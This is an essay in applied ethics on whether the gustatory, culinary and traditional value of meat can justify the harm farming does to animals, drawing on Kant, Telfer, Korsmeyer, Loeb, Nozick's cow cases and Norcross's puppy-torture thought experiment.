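# Whether aesthetic value can justify eating meat

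## The question and the terms it is put in

Most moral argument about meat concerns how much animals suffer on farms, whether an early death harms them, and whether they have rights. A smaller debate concerns what people get from eating them. Its participants mostly grant that farming seriously harms animals, but they disagree about whether the enjoyment of meat, the art of cooking it, or the customs built on it can justify eating it anyway. Writers often call the value of these goods aesthetic. The term can refer to any value of sensory enjoyment or, more narrowly, only to value that others should agree on and that makes something worth attending to for its own sake.

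Two students separately told Loren Lomasky, a political philosopher at the University of Virginia, that they knew it was wrong to eat meat, but "I like it too much to give it up". Lomasky (2014) recalls this in the first note of *Is It Wrong to Eat Animals?* and wonders whether he ought to have known it was wrong too. "Not unless it is true," he replies, and he goes on to deny that it is, partly because he thinks eating well belongs to an excellent life. The students' remark has at least three readings, and separating them requires a few terms.

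### Reasons, and what can happen to them

Suppose Tom has promised to help a friend move house on Saturday. The promise gives him a pro tanto reason to go, meaning a consideration that counts in favour of going but that other considerations can outweigh. On Saturday morning his small daughter has a high fever and nobody else can look after her. Her illness gives him a stronger reason to stay at home, so it outweighs the promise and he should stay. The promise still counts, which is why he ought to ring the friend, apologise and perhaps offer to come on Sunday.

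Now suppose the friend rings first to say that the sale has fallen through and nobody is moving. The promise then counts for nothing, rather than being outweighed by a stronger reason, and Tom owes no apology. This is a cancelled reason, a consideration that would normally count in favour of an act but has no weight in the case at hand. Pleasures may be cancelled too. If Tom is tempted to stay in bed partly because the thought of his friend alone on the stairs with a sofa amuses him, many people would deny that the amusement is even a small reason to stay there.

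In the last version, Tom wakes with a bad back, and lifting boxes would leave him sore for a week. The pain makes it permissible for him to stay at home despite his promise. Going would not be wrong or foolish, though, and if he carries the boxes anyway, he is a generous friend. Justifying force is the power to make an act permissible, and requiring force is the power to make omitting the act wrong or mistaken. The pain has justifying force but little requiring force, while the daughter's fever has both.

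The pleasure of food looks more like the bad back than the fever, because nobody does wrong by passing up a good steak. But a reason can have almost no requiring force and still justify a good deal, so it doesn't follow that the pleasure of steak is morally weightless. Both sides need a separate argument about how much the pleasure of meat justifies.

### What the students may have meant

They may have meant that the pleasure makes eating meat morally permissible. In that case, they used "wrong" loosely to mean pro tanto wrong: there is a serious moral reason against eating meat, but the pleasure is enough to justify eating it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Vegetarianism* also distinguishes what is pro tanto wrong from what is permissible all things considered. Everyone agrees, for example, that a parent may kill a grizzly bear if nothing else will save a child from it.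 People disagree about whether the pleasure of eating meat is also a strong enough justification.

Or they may have meant that eating meat is morally wrong even after every moral consideration is weighed, but that they still have enough reason to do it because the pleasure defeats the moral requirement in this case. Anyone who says this has to reject overridingness, the thesis that a moral requirement always defeats opposing non-moral reasons.

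The least flattering reading is weakness of will, meaning that the students kept eating meat even though they believed that, all things considered, they should stop. If so, their liking for meat explains what they did but does not justify it.

One way to tell these apart is to imagine a harmless pill that removes the taste for meat but no other pleasure of eating. A weak-willed student has good reason to take it, but one who thinks the pleasure outweighs the moral objections to eating meat should hesitate, as a music lover would over a pill that removed the love of music.

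Survey evidence fits the weak-willed reading, though only loosely. For *Early Attempts to Stop Eating Meat*, McGuire, Sabet and colleagues (2026) asked 1,063 people aged 18 to 26 in the United Kingdom about their childhoods. Nearly half had thought about giving up meat while growing up, and half of those had done it for a time. In a follow-up survey, 162 of the 181 who had stopped (89.5%) had since eaten meat again. When asked why, 32% mentioned taste, 31% health, 25% family and friends, and 24% convenience. The survey does not establish that these people still thought eating meat was wrong when they went back to it. Only 29% of those who had considered stopping traced the idea to concern for animals, so many of them may never have thought it was wrong.

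*An Investigation of Meat Eating in Samples from Australia and Germany* describes a questionnaire by the psychologist Hank Rothgerber that includes nearly the same sentence, "I enjoy eating meat too much to ever give it up". Lomasky's students said theirs as a confession, but Rothgerber counts agreement with his as a strategy for justifying meat.

### Two factual assumptions

Most of the debate assumes that well-planned diets without meat are adequate for most people in rich countries, because if people needed meat to stay healthy, that need would justify eating it without any appeal to flavour. It also assumes that most of the animals people eat come from intensive farms.

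Philosophers usually cite the Academy of Nutrition and Dietetics, the professional body of American dietitians, for the claim about diet. *Vegetarian Dietary Patterns for Adults* (Raj, Guest and colleagues, 2025) sets out the Academy's current position, which runs to the end of 2032. It says that appropriately planned vegetarian and vegan diets can be nutritionally adequate for adults and can bring long-term health benefits. The paper reports moderate-quality evidence that people on such diets get less cardiovascular disease. It also lists concerns, based on weaker evidence, including lower bone density, more fractures and lower levels of vitamins B12 and D among vegans.

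That is a narrower claim than the Academy used to make. Its 2016 position, which Ben Bramble quotes in his encyclopedia entry *Food Ethics*, covered every stage of life, including pregnancy, infancy and childhood. The 2025 paper leaves out everyone under 18 and pregnant and breastfeeding women, on the ground that they need separate guidance. Raj and her co-authors did not find that such diets are inadequate for these groups. But a philosopher who cites the 2016 position is now claiming more than the Academy does.

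The American government is more cautious about meatless diets. In *Dietary Guidelines for Americans, 2025–2030*, published in January 2026, the US Departments of Health and Human Services and of Agriculture told the public to eat protein at every meal from a variety of sources, including red meat. They warned that vegetarian diets often fall short in vitamins D and E, choline and iron, and gave a much longer list for vegan diets, including B12, calcium, zinc and protein. The Vegetarian Resource Group, an advocacy organisation, objects that analysts produced the vegan list by removing eggs and dairy from a vegetarian diet without replacing them. Either way, the departments recommend supplements, varied plant proteins and periodic checks of nutrient levels to vegetarians and vegans, rather than a return to meat. The dispute is about how much planning a meatless diet takes, and the assumption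 that people can be healthy without meat holds for a healthy adult with a supermarket and a pharmacy nearby.

The claim that people can do without meat is much less secure for those who cannot buy fortified foods, B12 tablets and a range of pulses. The Stanford Encyclopedia's entry sets aside people for whom seal is the only food for miles. The same guidelines recommend meat to pregnant women and small children, and the dietitians make no general claim about either group. For anyone in these groups, the first question about meat is medical or economic, and an argument from pleasure hardly arises.

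The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that the "vast majority" of the animals people eat come from industrial farms, which hold large numbers of animals at high density. Tens of billions of chickens alone die each year. Crowding leads pigs to bite tails and hens to peck one another, so farmers dock the tails and trim the beaks, in the United States typically without anaesthetic. Breeders have produced chickens whose bodies grow too heavy for their bones, which causes chronic pain. Some of the harm is done to improve the taste of the meat, as when farmers slaughter animals young.

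Lomasky disputes the description of factory farming more than the numbers. He complains that the term "factory-farming" lumps together quite different techniques for chickens, pigs and calves. He grants that some of it is brutal but thinks much of it allows animals lives that are good on balance, and he suspects that the films activists release show the worst cases. If he is right, the pleasure of eating meat has less suffering to outweigh. His point does not apply to the animals' deaths, which every kind of meat farming requires.

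Both assumptions appear in the standard argument against meat production, which runs as follows.

1. It is wrong to cause animals pain while raising them for food when there are readily available alternatives.
2. Industrial farming causes animals pain while raising them for food when there are readily available alternatives.
3. So industrial farming is wrong.

The argument needs a further step to connect the farmer's wrong to the diner's, and philosophers debate that step separately. The defence from pleasure applies earlier, to the question of what counts as "alternatives". Lentils are clearly an alternative to lamb if the point of dinner is nourishment. If the point is also to eat well, a lover of lamb will say that lentils are different and not as good. We then need to weigh the marginal gain, which is the extra enjoyment that meat gives over the best available meal without it. This is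 smaller than the whole pleasure of eating lamb, because a person who gives up lamb can still enjoy another meal.

### How people defend eating meat

Philosophers might be discussing a defence that few people outside philosophy use, and psychologists have studied which defences people give. In 2010 the psychologist Melanie Joy proposed that people defend eating meat as natural, normal and necessary. Piazza, Ruby and colleagues (2015), in *Rationalizing Meat Consumption*, added "nice", for the answer that meat tastes good, and tested how many of people's reasons these "4Ns" cover. They asked 176 meat-eating students at the University of Pennsylvania, and then 107 American adults online, to give three reasons why it is "OK" to eat meat. Independent raters placed 83% of the students' answers and 91% of the adults' answers in the four categories.

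McGuire, Bagus and colleagues (2025) ran the nearest recent replication, a British study titled *Reasoning to Justify Eating Animals Varies With Age*. They asked 289 people aged 9 to 78 whether eating animals is okay, and why.

| Study | Percentages are of | Necessary | Natural | Nice | Normal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Piazza and colleagues, students | answers | 36 | 17 | 18 | 12 |
| Piazza and colleagues, adults | answers | 42 | 23 | 16 | 10 |
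| McGuire and colleagues | people | 25 | 21 | 12 | 10 |

The rows are not quite comparable. The American figures are percentages of answers, and each person gave three, so 16% or 18% could mean that about half of the Americans mentioned taste. The British figures are percentages of people, including opponents of meat, who had no reason to praise its flavour; 27% of the British sample brought up animal welfare. In all three groups, though, necessity comes well ahead of taste.

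The order changes when researchers supply the statements and people only have to agree or disagree. In *Rationalisation of meat consumption in New Zealand adolescents*, 64.7% of the non-vegetarians agreed that meat is nice, the highest figure of the four, and 51.3% agreed that it is necessary, the lowest. Taste also comes first when researchers ask people why they choose meat, rather than asking them to defend eating it. *Consumption patterns and key motivational drivers*, a study of Spanish households, reports taste as the most common reason (41.2%). The comparison is rough because the countries and age groups differ, but it suggests that people eat meat largely for the taste and, when asked to defend it, cite health first.

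Perhaps they sense that taste makes a poor defence. Piazza and colleagues call it "a very weak moral defense", but that is their own moral judgement, and counting answers cannot support it. The more popular defence, that eating meat is necessary, is factually doubtful, at least for healthy adults in rich countries. Someone who gives up that defence but wants to go on eating meat has to appeal to something like pleasure.

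### Taste, art and tradition

"Nice" covers only one of the goods in dispute. Answers such as "I was raised eating meat" went under "normal", along with the quite different reason that most other people eat meat, and no category covered the art of cooking.

Lomasky gives an example in which these goods conflict. He observes that a whole roast turkey almost never comes out well, because the breast dries out in the time it takes to cook the legs. A cook who cared only about the food would cut up the bird and roast the parts separately. But families at Thanksgiving accept worse meat and worse cooking for the sake of the custom, because a large, whole bird carried to the table stands for plenty and good fortune.

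Gustatory pleasure is the enjoyment of the flavour, smell and texture of food. It doesn't require art or custom, and someone eating a bacon sandwich alone in a car can feel it. A defence of meat based on this pleasure has to show that meat adds enough of it to justify what happened to the pig, and the defence would fail if plant-based or cultivated bacon tasted the same. Culinary art is an achievement of cooks. A defence based on it has to show that the achievement depends on meat, and even then it applies only to cooking that achieves something, which excludes most of the chicken people eat. Tradition connects a dish to a family, a religion or a place, and an equally delicious substitute might not preserve that connection. But traditions tend to involve particular days and dishes, so this defence might justify eating turkey at Thanksgiving but not a turkey sandwich in March. Bramble notes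 that some people defend tradition as a right rather than a benefit, which would be a different kind of argument.

In practice the goods are hard to distinguish, even for the person eating. In *Why the right resists veg(etari)anism*, Ioannidou, Harlow and colleagues (2026) showed 870 British adults, none of them vegan, pictures of cheese, yoghurt and chocolate, labelling each product as ordinary dairy for half of them and as a plant-based alternative for the rest. People rated the products almost one point higher under the dairy label, on a seven-point scale of appeal, expected taste and willingness to eat. Nobody tasted anything, and the foods were not meat, but some of what people attribute to flavour evidently comes from what they believe the food to be. The preference for dairy was stronger among those who favour social hierarchy and, to a lesser extent, among those attached to authority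 and convention.

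## Whether the taste of food is an aesthetic value

A diner who calls the lamb delicious may mean only that he is enjoying it, or also that it is good and that anyone with a decent palate would agree. Philosophers disagree about whether flavour can ever support the second claim. The answer matters to the debate over eating meat because people make large sacrifices for music, painting and old buildings, and someone who defends eating meat by appealing to the aesthetic value of its flavour seems to be asking for the same allowance.

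### The agreeable and the beautiful

The modern debate goes back to 1790, when Immanuel Kant, in *The Critique of Judgement*, separated the beautiful from the merely agreeable and put food and wine with the agreeable. Kant calls a pleasure interested if it involves caring whether the object exists. A man asked whether a palace is beautiful might answer that he would be happier in a comfortable hut or, like an Iroquois chief whom Kant mentions, that the best thing in Paris is the eating-houses. Kant doesn't object to either answer, but he thinks neither addresses the question, which is whether the look of the palace pleases the man, even if he doesn't care whether it exists.

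Kant holds that pleasure in beauty is disinterested, meaning that it doesn't depend on desire for the object or on whether the object exists. Pleasure in food fails this test, because enjoying a dish makes people want more food like it, and only real food can satisfy them. Hunger also makes people undiscriminating. Kant cites the proverb "Hunger is the best sauce" and concludes that nobody can tell whether a hungry person has taste.

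Kant argues that we expect others to agree with our judgments of beauty because the pleasure behind them doesn't depend on desire. Someone whose pleasure depends on a desire has no reason to expect the same pleasure in people who want other things. But when his pleasure doesn't depend on a desire, he can find nothing private in himself to explain it, so he supposes that it rests on something everybody shares and expects everybody to feel it. This inference can be wrong because he may have overlooked a private liking, and Kant concedes that people often make this mistake.

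Kant observes that a man who says Canary wine is agreeable does not mind if a friend tells him to say "agreeable to me". But he thinks it would be ridiculous to defend a building as "beautiful for me", because anyone who calls it beautiful demands that other people like it too, and finds fault with them if they don't.

Kant counts some preferences in colour and sound, like preferences in food, as matters of the agreeable, so he did not simply rank the eye and ear above the tongue. Some people love violet and others find it dull, for example, and some prefer wind instruments to strings. He also noticed how much people agree about food. We say that a host who pleases all his guests has taste, although the rules he follows are generalisations from experience and have exceptions. Kant explains why people use the word "taste" for judgements of beauty by comparing a poem to a dish. A diner who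 is told that he likes every ingredient in a dish will still try it before he praises it, and argument cannot make a person find a poem beautiful either.

Even if Kant were wrong and the taste of food could be beautiful, this would help a defender of meat less than he might hope. In Kant's strict sense, pleasure in the beautiful includes no wish for the object to exist, so finding roast lamb beautiful would be an odd reason to raise and slaughter a lamb. The defender might want there to be lamb so that he can keep having the pleasure, but then he is appealing to the worth of his enjoyment, as he could have done if lamb were merely agreeable. Nor does anyone have a duty to enjoy himself. Kant calls such an obligation "a patent absurdity", which fits the idea that pleasure has little force to require action.

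### Wide and narrow aesthetic value

Kant calls judgements of the agreeable and of the beautiful "aesthetic" because both express a feeling rather than knowledge of the object. In *Morality and Aesthetics of Food*, Liao and Meskin derive the wide and narrow senses of aesthetic value from this usage. The wide sense includes the agreeable as well as the beautiful, while the narrow sense is roughly limited to the beautiful, where we think other people should agree with our judgement and give the object their attention.

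Meat plainly has aesthetic value in the wide sense, but this only means that people enjoy it. A defence of eating meat that appeals to more than the pleasure of its taste has to show that its flavour has aesthetic value in the narrow sense. Liao and Meskin think everyday food, from ramen to spinach salad, can have such value, and they draw on several other philosophers to explain how.

Monroe reportedly keeps Kant's condition and argues that eaters sometimes meet it. Someone who tastes a broth slowly, trying to do justice to it, is doing more than satisfying an appetite. Three Quarks Daily's *Re-Thinking the Aesthetics of Food* adds that diners at a twelve-course tasting menu stop being hungry long before the last course. Kant himself says that people show whether they have taste once they have had all they want. A Kantian can answer that diners have desires other than hunger, since a full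 diner may still long for one more mouthful. But a concertgoer may also long to hear the slow movement again, and that doesn't mean she wasn't listening properly.

Kendall Walton does not require aesthetic pleasure to be disinterested. For him, it is roughly pleasure that includes pleasure in one's own admiration of something. A diner who only likes a sauce has an ordinary pleasure, but if she also admires the way the lemon balances the butter, and enjoys admiring it, her pleasure is aesthetic. For Robert Stecker, aesthetic experience requires only discriminating attention to a thing's forms, qualities or meanings, for their own sake or for the sake of the experience. On his view, anything people can attend to in this way may have aesthetic value, and flavours clearly qualify.

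These accounts seem right about food, but they also apply to food without meat. The lemon and butter served on sole could also go on asparagus, and a good lentil soup rewards attention too. So anyone who defends eating meat by appeal to narrow aesthetic value still has to say how much of that value a cook loses by leaving meat out.

### Cookery as a minor art

If flavours can have the kind of value that paintings have, cooking might be an art. Telfer argues in *Food as Art* that it is, but only a simple and minor one. On her account, liking cottage cheese with rye bread for the contrast of flavour and texture is an aesthetic reaction, while liking it for the fibre is not. The reaction must be fairly intense, which excludes people who enjoy their food without noticing what it is. The person may also think others should share the reaction, as when someone who prefers grapefruit without sugar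 thinks everyone else ought to come round to it.

Telfer defines a work of art as something that people intend or use wholly or largely for aesthetic consideration. Most food does not meet this definition, but some cooks design a meal as a pattern of flavours. She quotes a 1971 book of dinner-party menus that pairs smoked haddock croquettes with tartare sauce because the cold sharpness offsets the richness of the fish. She compares a recipe to a musical composition and the cook to a performer, who has to interpret instructions such as "season to taste".

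Telfer thinks food is a simple art because combinations of flavour cannot become very complex. When the philosopher Monroe Beardsley asked why there are no taste symphonies, she replied that he should have asked about preludes. She considers the art minor because a dish cannot last, and because food cannot depict the world, express emotion or move us as the major arts can. A cook may make a pie out of love, but love is then the cook's motive, and the pie does not express it the way sad music expresses sadness. Good food may elate or startle people, but it does not bring them to tears.

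Meskin rejects most of this in *The Art of Food*. Musical improvisations and Jean Tinguely's self-destructing works are also transient, and people do not think less of music or sculpture for it. Much architecture and music represents nothing. On whether food can move anyone, he fears that Telfer "just wasn't going to the right restaurants". This is more a joke than an argument, though it is hard to see what argument would settle the matter.

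Carolyn Korsmeyer's reply concerns meaning. In *Making Sense of Taste* (1999) she borrows the notion of exemplification from the philosopher Nelson Goodman. A tailor's swatch has a pattern and also refers to it, which is how it can serve as a sample. A curry covered in bright chillies is spicy and also draws attention to its spiciness. In a related way, chicken soup can express care: in some cultures it is a home remedy, and its gentle richness and ease of swallowing support that meaning. (Korsmeyer also thinks that cruelty to an animal can leave a trace in the flavour of its meat.)

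The philosopher Roger Scruton objects that the meanings people find in flavours are only associations, learned from the settings in which they eat. He contrasts wine with painting, since a viewer can see St Jerome in Titian's painting but nobody can taste a prophet in a wine. Korsmeyer (2017), in *Taste and Other Senses*, thinks he is largely right about that contrast but denies that it leaves flavours without meaning. She points out that listeners might not hear the summer storm in Vivaldi without the programme notes. She too does not call cookery a fine art, because it lacks the right history, but she thinks it matters more that food and art both work as systems of symbols.

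Telfer concludes from her ranking that a person short of time or money can reasonably put the major arts first, and that a government with a limited budget does well to subsidise them before restaurants. She is not discussing animals there. But if cookery can be an art and still have a weaker claim to public money than opera, then showing that it is an art is not enough to show that it should take priority over other things, such as the interests of animals.

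### What experts know

Walton's and Stecker's accounts explain how food can reward attention, but not what would entitle a diner to other people's agreement, which is the other half of narrow aesthetic value. Liao and Meskin observe that people talk as though they had this entitlement. People recommend restaurants, and they say that they liked a dish because it was delicious, but hardly ever that it was delicious because they liked it. Liao and Meskin use the philosopher Peter Railton's interpretation of David Hume to explain how such talk could be true.

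Hume's "Of the Standard of Taste" looks for a rule that could reconcile people's different sentiments. It retells a story from *Don Quixote* in which two men sample the wine in a large cask. Both say the wine is good, but one says it tastes slightly of leather and the other says it tastes slightly of iron. Everyone laughs at them until someone empties the cask and finds an old key on a leather thong.

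Railton develops the idea in *Aesthetic value, moral value, and the ambitions of naturalism* (1998). People share much of their sensory and mental equipment, and some things suit it better and more lastingly than others. Practised, unprejudiced judges with delicate palates and wide experience are better at detecting what suits it. Their joint verdict is evidence of a thing's value but does not create it, just as an accurate watch shows the time but does not determine it. The judges' basic equipment must also remain like everyone else's. If training altered it, they would become authorities only on their own taste.

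Experts can discriminate between tastes. Worth, in *Taste*, describes the examination for master sommeliers, in which candidates must identify a wine's type, region and year by tasting it. She adds that experts can recognise a well-made dish even if it contains something they dislike, such as beetroot in her own case. But discriminating is not the same as judging value. The key and thong prove that there was iron and leather in the wine, but not that these made it worse. Railton's account also assumes that people's palates are basically alike, which Liao and Meskin call an open empirical question. Coriander leaf tastes of soap to some people because of a variation in their smell receptors, and practice seems unlikely to change that.

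Don Loeb's *Gastronomic Realism* (2003) examines the view that some foods are better than others, and not just healthier, whatever anyone believes about them. Loeb admits that this sounds silly, but many of the arguments that philosophers use to defend objective moral facts work about equally well for food. Moral realists point out that cruelty seems bad in itself and not merely disliked, and a pad thai can seem that way too. Moral realists also explain moral disagreement by ignorance and distraction, and a gastronomic realist can explain disagreement about food in the same way. A child who prefers macaroni cheese to tripe may never have tried tripe, and Loeb's son thought haggis excellent until he was told where it came from. Loeb, who does not believe in moral facts, was tempted to conclude that moral realism is as silly as gastronomic realism, but he withheld judgement.

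The comparison between food and art can also weaken the case for eating meat. *Value Realism and Idiosyncrasy* describes an argument by Paul Boghossian that judgements of beauty do not differ in kind from judgements of flavour. Since we are convinced that no flavour objectively deserves to please us, he argues, we should give up the objectivity of beauty too. If he is right, a defender of meat cannot use the comparison with art to show that the taste of food has objective value.

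Loeb's most useful point for the question of meat assumes that gastronomic realism is true. Suppose he knows that a certain food is excellent, but it still tastes awful to him after every effort to like it. He sees nothing irrational in choosing something worse that he enjoys more, and he can hardly imagine anyone doing otherwise. Railton's account gives a diner a reason to listen to experts, because they may know what he would enjoy if his palate improved. If it doesn't improve, he no longer has that reason. So someone who gives up beef for chickpeas, even if every critic prefers beef, may miss something good but isn't being irrational. Worth similarly denies that there are aesthetic obligations, and she does not blame people who choose McDonald's over the traditional food she loves.

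Loeb's point does not strengthen the case against eating meat, because he says the same about moral demands. Even if they are objective, a person still has to decide whether to be governed by them. And the excellence of a food may help justify eating it even if that excellence obliges nobody to do so.

### A burger, a stew and a tasting menu

Suppose a hungry man buys a beefburger at a motorway service station and finishes it in four minutes. His pleasure is agreeable in Kant's sense and may be intense, so the burger has plenty of wide aesthetic value. It has little narrow value for him, since he barely notices what he is eating. Mass-produced food can still have narrow value. Telfer allows that if a chef at Marks and Spencer created a superb pie, every one of the thousands of copies could be a work of art. Worth objects to heavily processed foods, some of which she calls "taste bombs", because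 their additives make people want to keep eating, so the delight comes from continuing to eat rather than from savouring a bite. If the man slowed down and attended to the pickle against the fat, Stecker would allow that his experience was aesthetic, even if it didn't improve his opinion of the burger.

On Sunday the same man eats his mother's beef stew. She has altered the recipe over the years, much as a jazz musician arranges a standard tune, which makes her an artist on Telfer's account. For Korsmeyer, the stew can also mean home and comfort. But if a guest finds it heavy, nobody accuses him of having a bad palate. The family doesn't demand that others agree with them, so by Kant's test much of what they love about the stew is merely agreeable. Scruton would say the rest is association. Even so, they would miss the stew far more than they would miss any restaurant.

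A tasting menu has the best claim to narrow aesthetic value. The chef intends the diners to study each course, and they do, comparing it with the one before and discussing it afterwards, when they are no longer hungry. Meskin counts some of the cooking at El Bulli and The Fat Duck, restaurants famous for their experiments, as a new hybrid art form. Korsmeyer is wary of resting the case for taste on such restaurants, because the food still has to taste good and aiming at pleasure limits what any art can express. The El Bulli dish that Liao and Meskin describe is an imitation olive made from olive oil and olive juice. Some of the most celebrated work of ambitious kitchens evidently does not depend on meat, though this does not show that those kitchens could do without it.

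The tasting menu, then, has the most aesthetic value in the narrow sense, and the burger has the least. But the eaters would probably mind losing the stew most, and a burger after a long drive may well give more pleasure than the eleventh course of a tasting menu.

### From aesthetic value to weight

These rankings cause trouble for a tempting argument:

1. The flavour of lamb has aesthetic value.
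2. Aesthetic value can justify serious harm to animals.
3. So the flavour of lamb can justify serious harm to animals.

If "aesthetic" has its wide sense, the first premise is obvious, but the second amounts to the claim that enjoyment can justify the harm, which is what the two sides dispute. In the narrow sense, the first premise is defensible, and the second may be true in some cases. For example, a city might be right to save a great cathedral even if the repairs killed the bats in its roof. But something can have very little aesthetic value in the narrow sense. Telfer mentions a person who admires the pattern that some factory chimneys make. This reaction is aesthetic, but nobody would let the factory poison a river for the sake of the pattern.

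The defender therefore needs a premise about how much aesthetic value counts against harm. He might argue that the kind of value matters, and that perhaps a little aesthetic value in the narrow sense outweighs a great deal of ordinary pleasure or pain, much as John Stuart Mill held that some pleasures are higher in quality than others. Or he might argue from the amount, in which case he has to show that meat adds a great deal to what a good cook can do without it. Telfer's ranking of the arts cannot support either premise, because it compares food with opera and painting, and Railton's experts cannot help either, because they compare one dish with another. Even Meskin, who thinks that some food is art, warns that people can be self-indulgent about art too, and he would rather defend food "on its own terms". For lamb, that means showing that the extra value the diner gets from it is large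 enough to justify the harm to the animal.

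## Comparisons between eating meat and other pleasures that harm animals

Nobody knows how much pleasure from eating meat would outweigh the loss of an animal's life, so philosophers often argue by comparison. They describe another pleasure that harms animals, ask whether it would justify the harm, and look for a relevant difference between it and the pleasure of eating meat. Anyone who condemns the other pleasure and can't find a difference must either condemn eating meat for pleasure too or withdraw the first condemnation.

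### Nozick's cows

Some of the oldest and best of these comparisons come from Robert Nozick's *Constraints and Animals*, a few pages of his libertarian book *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974) about what people may do to animals and for what purposes. Milburn (2017), in *Robert Nozick on nonhuman animals*, points out that Nozick was writing before Peter Singer's *Animal Liberation* and Tom Regan's *The Case for Animal Rights*, and that commentators have mostly passed over these pages, which one of them thought were a waste of space.

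Nozick first asks whether animals count for anything. Suppose you feel like snapping your fingers to some music, and you know that by a strange causal connection the snap will kill 10,000 contented cows that nobody owns. Nozick expects readers to agree that you shouldn't snap, whether the cows would die in great pain or instantly and painlessly. The objection can't be that you would destroy someone's property, because nobody owns the cows, and you can't defend the killing as merciful, because they are contented. So the cows themselves count for something. The case doesn't show how much they count, because it weighs a very small pleasure against the deaths of a great many cows.

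Some people would agree that the snap is wrong, but not because of what it does to the cows. They think killing animals for pleasure brutalises people and makes them more likely to kill one another. Nozick asks why it would make anyone dangerous to people if doing anything to an animal is perfectly all right in itself. He argues that someone who enjoys hitting a baseball squarely is no more likely to hit a person's head, because he knows the difference between the two. Nozick concedes that whether killing animals has this effect is an empirical question, but he wonders whether butchers commit more murders than other people who keep knives around.

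Turning to meat, Nozick assumes, as most of this debate does, that Americans can be just as healthy without it, and at no greater cost. They then gain only the pleasure of the food from eating animals. He doesn't belittle that pleasure, but he weighs only the extra pleasure that meat gives over the alternatives against the animals' lives and pain. If a diner would give roast lamb nine out of ten and the best available meatless dinner seven, we should weigh only the two-point difference against the lamb's death. Nozick doesn't estimate the real difference, which would have to be measured with blind tastings.

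To judge whether the gain is enough, Nozick first compares eating meat with hunting, which he assumes is wrong if people do it merely for fun. But the fun of hunting lies in chasing and killing, so it may be a special case. He therefore imagines a pleasure that has nothing to do with animals. Suppose he enjoys swinging a baseball bat, and a cow is standing in front of the only place he can swing it. If he swings, he will smash the cow's skull. He wouldn't enjoy that part, only using his muscles and swinging well. He could touch his toes instead, but he wouldn't enjoy it as much. Nozick asks whether he may swing the bat for the extra enjoyment, and whether he may do it every day with a different animal in the way. He then asks what principle would permit killing animals for the extra pleasure of eating them but forbid this.

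One difference is that the man with the bat gains nothing from the cow's death, whereas a diner can't have beef unless a cow dies. Nozick therefore changes the case so that someone kills the animal for a bone, because a bat made of bone gives a pleasure that no other bat quite matches. The death is now a means to the pleasure, as it is with beef. This hardly makes the killing easier to justify, since people usually think it harder to justify harming someone as a means than as a side effect. Nozick also asks whether hiring somebody else to do the killing would make it more justifiable.

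The bone bat is also a better parallel in a way Nozick doesn't mention. The man in the earlier case kills a cow for every session of exercise, but a bone bat would last for hundreds of swings, just as one cow provides hundreds of meals. A defender of beef can fairly ask us to count all those meals. This point helps a defender of chicken much less, because a family can finish a chicken in one evening.

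Nozick warns that arguments of this kind may show that two of a person's judgements conflict, but not which one he should change. A reader who can't find a principle that separates swinging the bat from eating meat might decide that swinging the bat is all right after all. The cases also don't help much in assigning exact weights to different animals. Nozick himself thought that the extra benefits of meat don't justify Americans in eating it, and concluded, "So we shouldn't." This sets him apart from several later libertarians, including Lomasky, whom Milburn lists among the critics of animal rights.

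One proposed difference is that farm animals, unlike the cow in front of the bat, exist only because people want to eat them. If their lives are worth living, the practice seems to benefit them. In response, Nozick imagines a couple who already have as many children as the law allows. They propose to have one more and kill it for food at age three, arguing that otherwise it would never live at all. Nobody would accept this, because once a child exists, it has claims against its parents, even if they had it in order to violate those claims. Nozick thinks animals may have weaker claims of the same sort. The argument from existence has still had a recent revival. *Can We Eat Animals Whose Existence Depends on It?* (2025) reconstructs what its author considers the best version, which applies only to farms with high welfare standards, and finds important limits even in that version.

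### Fred's chocolate

The man with the bat kills his cow quickly, but most farm animals live so badly that their deaths aren't the main complaint. In *Puppies, Pigs, and People*, Norcross (2004) describes a case closer to intensive farming. The police find 26 small wire cages in the basement of a man called Fred, with a puppy in each. Fred keeps each puppy for 26 weeks, slices off its nose and paws with a hot knife and no anaesthetic, and then butchers it. At his trial he explains that a car accident damaged the gland that secretes "cocoamone", the hormone that enables people to enjoy chocolate. Chocolate now tastes bland to him, though other foods taste as good as ever. Puppies' brains produce the hormone if the puppies suffer badly for long enough, and each puppy supplies Fred with enough for a week.

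Fred says he is not a sadist. He feels sorry for the puppies and would gladly use a method that didn't hurt them. He admits that he would be at least as healthy without chocolate, but he thinks his life would be unacceptably poor. He uses 52 puppies a year, about twice the 25 chickens that Norcross attributes to the average American chicken eater.

Norcross assumes that everyone will condemn Fred, and argues:

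1. If torturing puppies for the sake of a flavour is wrong, then so is supporting factory farming.
2. Torturing puppies for the sake of a flavour is wrong.
3. So supporting factory farming is wrong.

Most objections deny the conditional by pointing to a difference between Fred and an ordinary shopper. For example, Fred does the cutting himself. Norcross replies that we would think no better of Fred if he were squeamish and paid someone else to do it.

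Many shoppers also have little idea how farmers treat the animals. Norcross accepts this as a difference and narrows his claim to people who know at least some of the facts, which he says now includes anyone who has read his article. Ignorance seems to affect how much we should blame a shopper, rather than whether the pleasure of eating chicken justifies the chicken's treatment.

A more serious difference is that Fred could save puppies by giving up chocolate, whereas the poultry industry is too large for one customer's choice to affect it. In one of his two replies, Norcross asks us to imagine eating the best chocolate mousse of our lives at a restaurant in Alabama, then learning that the coffee served with it contained cocoamone from tortured puppies. The state's cocoamone industry is so large that a second order would make no difference to it, but Norcross thinks no decent person would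 order the dessert again knowing where the cocoamone came from.

His other answer is that a single customer may well make a difference. Suppose 250 million Americans eat 25 chickens each per year, and the industry cuts production only when another 10,000 of them give up chicken. Each person who does so has about one chance in 10,000 of triggering the cut, but the cut would spare 250,000 birds a year. The person therefore spares an average of 25 birds a year, the number they used to eat. Norcross admits that he made up the threshold of 10,000, but says the true figure doesn't matter because a higher threshold would mean a proportionately larger cut.

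The average is 25 because he assumes that the industry cuts production by the number of birds its customers stop buying. If lower demand also made chicken cheaper, so that other people bought more of it, the average would be smaller, though probably not zero. Abstaining may also sometimes spare no animal any pain. Harris and Galvin (2012), in *'Pass the Cocoamone, Please'*, describe how this seems to commit a utilitarian, for whom only the consequences matter, to being an "opportunistic carnivore", who eats meat whenever refusing it would do no good. But the opportunist's excuse is that eating the meat does no harm, not that his pleasure outweighs the harm, so the excuse would hold even if he hardly liked the food.

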